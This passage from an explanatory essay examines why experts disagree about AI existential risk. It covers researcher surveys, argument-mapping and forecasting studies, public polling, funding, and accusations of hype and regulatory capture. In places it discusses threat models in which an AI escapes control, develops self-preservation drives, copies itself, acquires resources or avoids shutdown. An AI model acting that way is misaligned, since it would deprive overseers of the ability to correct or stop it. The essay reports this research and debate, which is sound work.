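The administration's policy towards China is also mixed. Bessent discussed rogue agents and AI-assisted attacks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in September, and the administration planned to propose a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. This could help both governments contain an agent that had already escaped. A treaty or the third step of Amodei's plan would also require each country to check what the other was building, but Trump has said he doesn't want an AI safety deal with China.

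## Who disagrees and why: surveys, premises and motives

Most AI researchers are more worried about AI than LeCun and much less worried than Yudkowsky. The fullest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who has also done research for MIRI. Since 2016, she has run four surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences and in the leading journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 survey, sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

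The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents. Grace and her colleagues asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high figures.

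*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers surveyed, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome from AI as bad as human extinction. Those outcomes included some that people would survive. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That misdescribes the question and hides how widely the answers varied.

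The wording of the questions affected the answers a good deal. Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The median answer to the version about people being unable to control AI was 10 per cent, twice that for the general version, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The forecasts of AI's abilities were even less consistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. These inconsistencies make the survey poor evidence of how large the danger is, though it is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously.

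It also shows that optimism and worry often go together. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. In a different survey, however, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The two findings are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

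### Who answers surveys

Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation obscured the topic, that respondents were paid, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. These are good reasons to doubt that the bias is large, but they don't rule out a large one. Of every 100 researchers AI Impacts contacted, 15 answered, compared with 4 in a similar 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. About eight of the 15 gave a risk of 5 per cent or more. If none of the 85 who didn't answer shared that view, the typical researcher would be much less worried than the survey suggests.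 That is unlikely, because people could hardly avoid a question they didn't know was coming.

People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can give very different estimates from AI researchers in general. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard began, the audience gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent in answer to a question adapted from Grace's, which had gone to researchers who had published papers on AI of any kind.

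Two newer studies suggest considerable concern about the pace of AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about the latest systems, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join AI companies, and employees may gain if investors expect it too.

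### What the public wants

The American public also leans towards caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, the Trump administration's main reason for not slowing down.

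But someone can think AI is moving too fast without fearing extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that he worried mainly about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the month before, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. That position is closer to pacing than to the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want.

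### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Severin Field, a researcher on a fellowship in Cambridge, asked experts about the beliefs behind their level of concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Most had published at a major AI conference or were doctoral students. Two-thirds were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study.

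Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and each group's average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

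| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
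| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The statement in the first row is mild, so 77 per cent agreement with it is weak evidence of a consensus. Since 43 per cent of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

The groups differed more about whether people could switch AI off than about whether it would develop a drive for self-preservation. Almost all the safety researchers thought people could not always switch it off, while the others were divided. The last row shows that many respondents shared LeCun's doubt that existing methods would lead to AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. AI has since done original work in mathematics, so opinion may have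 shifted.

### Does ignorance explain low concern?

Field also found that many experts barely knew the central ideas of AI safety. His abstract states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the coffee robot, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. So more than 37 per cent had heard of it, since some of the 63 per cent had too.

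People who knew less about AI safety ideas also tended to worry less about AI risk. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight, 41 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Reading about AI safety might make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about it, and people who find the basic premises implausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary.

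The safety researchers could also create such a link by themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 ordinary experts know the literature, and half of those 20 are worried, as are half of the other 80, so knowledge makes no difference. If ten safety researchers who all know the literature and all worry are added, 20 of the 30 people who know it are worried, or 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of the rest.

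Field's experiment gives the ignorance theory little support. He gave each participant one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to show that any text had an effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage, so more reading might still change minds. LeCun can't be an example of ignorance, since he debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

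### Taking the arguments apart

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points at which optimistic and pessimistic arguments diverge. Their material was 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models in four steps:

1. Two models independently summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, and a third combined their summaries.
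2. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any that the speaker had left unstated. They sorted the premises into claims about present or past facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions.
3. They compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, they judged that 82 per cent contradicted each other.
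4. They looked for the premises that clashed in each contradictory pair, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

The table compares how often each type of premise appeared with how often it caused a root disagreement. The examples come from LeCun's and Yampolskiy's interviews.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
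|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A personal AI assistant will block attempts at manipulation | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 11% | 26% |
| Fact | People have always found countermeasures to new technology | 39% | 19% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 17% | 11% |
| Definition | Controlling superintelligence means keeping it safe permanently | About 5% | About 4% |

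Guests cited facts more than any other kind of premise but seldom disagreed about them. Forecasts made up only a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the root disagreements. This is encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle disagreements about forecasts or causes, whereas people who want different things may have to bargain. But a forecast about superintelligence might only be settled once superintelligence exists, which would be too late for the answer to be useful.

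### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's 2024 interview with one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who, according to Field's references, puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent. LeCun concluded that people have overstated the catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system rewrote itself and met hostile people.

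Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI could do at the time. The models found three root disagreements:

- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters from which nobody can recover.

Four other disagreements all followed from the one about gradual progress.

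The two conclusions are less opposed than they look. A risk can be manageable without a guarantee of safety. Engineers can't guarantee that no airliner will ever crash, but they have made flying very safe. Yampolskiy needs a guarantee only because he thinks a single failure could be final. The disagreement therefore depends again on whether people could correct a serious failure in time, and the evidence on that from 2026 is mixed.

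### Weaknesses of the podcast study

Koçak and colleagues do not judge whose premises are true, or whether guests privately believe what they say. The guests are also an unusual sample, since Fridman chose them and many are famous. People who welcome machines replacing humans may be rare among them. The percentages hardly capture the disagreement about values that such people would add.

Language models also made most of the judgements, and they supplied at least one unstated premise for 76 per cent of the conclusions. Because speakers leave values unstated more often than facts, the models had to infer values more often too, and may have inferred agreement between the two sides where there was none. But values made up a third of all disagreements in the study's debate about AI companions, which suggests that the method can detect conflicts over values.

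Some of the models' labels are also debatable. The models labelled the dispute about countermeasures as factual, but a human reader might reasonably have called it a forecast, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every historical case and still disagree about whether the pattern would hold for superintelligence. The percentages are therefore better used as a rough ranking than as exact measurements.

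Two doctoral students checked the models' work on thirty summaries. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 extracted arguments. In June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but these came from a newer version of the output for the same thirty summaries, and new summaries would have been a harder test. The students were checking whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly, which is easier than deciding why two people disagree.

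### Bringing the two sides together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct method. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work together over several months. The concerned participants were all specialists in AI or related risks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

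After the discussion, the median sceptic still gave a 0.12 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 20 per cent. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an organisation such as METR discovering that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this would happen would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

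The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Many sceptics evidently thought that AI might go badly wrong, though not in the near future.

Rosenberg and colleagues also concluded that beliefs about how the world works mattered more than moral values. Koçak and colleagues point out that they reached the same conclusion by a completely different method, without the participants' help. This agreement makes the finding more credible, because sceptics who spent months talking to their opponents had plenty of chances to raise a conflict of values that might not come up in a podcast interview. But the collaboration also shows that identifying a disagreement may do little to resolve it, at least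 among people who have already thought hard about the subject.

### Fear as advertising

Each side also attributes the other's views to self-interest. A common suspicion is that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products look powerful. If that were the whole explanation, people at the companies would sound more frightened in public than in private, and people with nothing to sell would be calm.

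Coxon's post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, described the opposite. His is only one account, though at least two current colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger. Academics are also worried, and in Field's survey they agreed slightly more strongly than people in industry that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Employees have also asked for something that might cost their companies money. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, but they asked only for the means to slow down, which costs them little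 now. Their statement that companies may be close to automating AI research would also please investors. The letter is therefore weaker evidence against the hype theory than Coxon's decision to leave before any of his shares had vested.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to their own advantage, for example by supporting safety requirements that small competitors can't afford. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting this. At about the same time, Ng said that some large companies were using the fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models.

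In 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 tested the accusation that leading AI companies want rules to keep out competitors. It would have required safety plans and precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted most small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though companies with that motive should at least have welcomed a bill on dangerous AI. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Hinton and Bengio, who had no such company to protect, supported the bill. The governor vetoed it that September.

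Altman's record fits a different kind of self-interest, in which a company can gain from sounding responsible while regulation is unlikely and then resist it once it becomes likely. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Such a motive would be a fair reason to distrust the company's promises about regulation, but it wouldn't show that the danger it described was imaginary.

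### Distraction from present harms

Lennard's complaint that talk of the apocalypse distracts people from existing harms can be tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then asked how worried they were.

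Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but it doesn't rule out distraction where time and money are limited. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment can't spend the same million on studying biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions soon after people read a few headlines, so they could not test the effect of years of news coverage. However, some measures serve both causes. Outside audits and legal liability, for instance, could apply to a biased system as well as a dangerous one.

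### Money on both sides

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money, has strongly influenced work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest grant-maker, has funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2023 Politico reported that its money was also paying for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Critics conclude that a few rich donors created the alarm.

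The money probably influences how many people study catastrophic risk and which questions they ask. Grace, for example, asks researchers for the probability of extinction, while someone with other priorities might ask what worries them most and get very different results. But donors can't have created the basic worry, because Vinge was writing about it in 1993, long before the movement existed. Some of the funded research may also have disappointed its funders, such as the report by Rosenberg and colleagues that months of discussion had barely changed the sceptics' views.

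The backlash against the alarm has rich supporters too. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments that backs politicians who oppose strict AI rules. Meta set up campaign groups of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. OpenAI's leaders were on both sides, since Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Brockman was paying to oppose the sort of rules many other signatories wanted. It is therefore hard to treat either the alarm or the backlash as the industry's agreed message.

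If a financial interest is a reason to discount one person's opinion, it should count equally against the opinion of anyone else who has one. The table applies this standard to some of the people in the dispute.

| Who | What they gain if people believe them | What fits badly with that motive |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs needs investors to think language models are not enough, and strict rules could cost it money | He made similar arguments years before founding it, though he was working for Facebook |
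| Marc Andreessen | His firm invests in AI companies | Little, because his views and his investments point the same way |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's products look more powerful, and rules might hurt competitors more | Anthropic has delayed the training of its next model |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Public attention | He left Google to speak about the dangers |
| Jacob Coxon | Public attention | He gave up his unvested shares |
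| Safety researchers | Grants and jobs depend on concern about AI | Some publish results that weaken the case for alarm |

LeCun's motives are as open to question as Amodei's. His company gives him a direct interest in two of his main claims, that language models are a dead end and that AI needs no special restrictions. LeCun's long consistency suggests that he is sincere, and Amodei's willingness to keep raising an unpopular subject suggests that he is too. But sincere people can be wrong, and self-interest can affect what they find convincing without their noticing.

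### What a motive can show

A simple formula shows how much an interested person's word is worth:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of hearing it if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and an expert would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing the expert make it triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. But if the expert has a strong interest and would make the claim 90 per cent of the time either way, the odds stay at 1 to 9.

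A motive can make an expert's word worthless as evidence, but the claim is then as likely as it was before the expert spoke. The expert's word would count against the claim only if the expert were more likely to make it when it was false. Proving that Amodei profits from fear would leave the danger as likely as other evidence suggests, and the same applies to LeCun's profits and his claims about the failings of language models.

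A statement against a person's own interest is stronger evidence of what they believe than one that serves it. Coxon's resignation is therefore some evidence of what he believed, though he could still be wrong about the future.

None of this matters much when other people can check the argument. Readers can work out whether the coffee robot does better by pressing the button without knowing who paid Russell. One of the models LeCun helped to develop is small enough for independent researchers to test his claims about it without trusting his company. But they can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so they have to rely on METR's judgement there.
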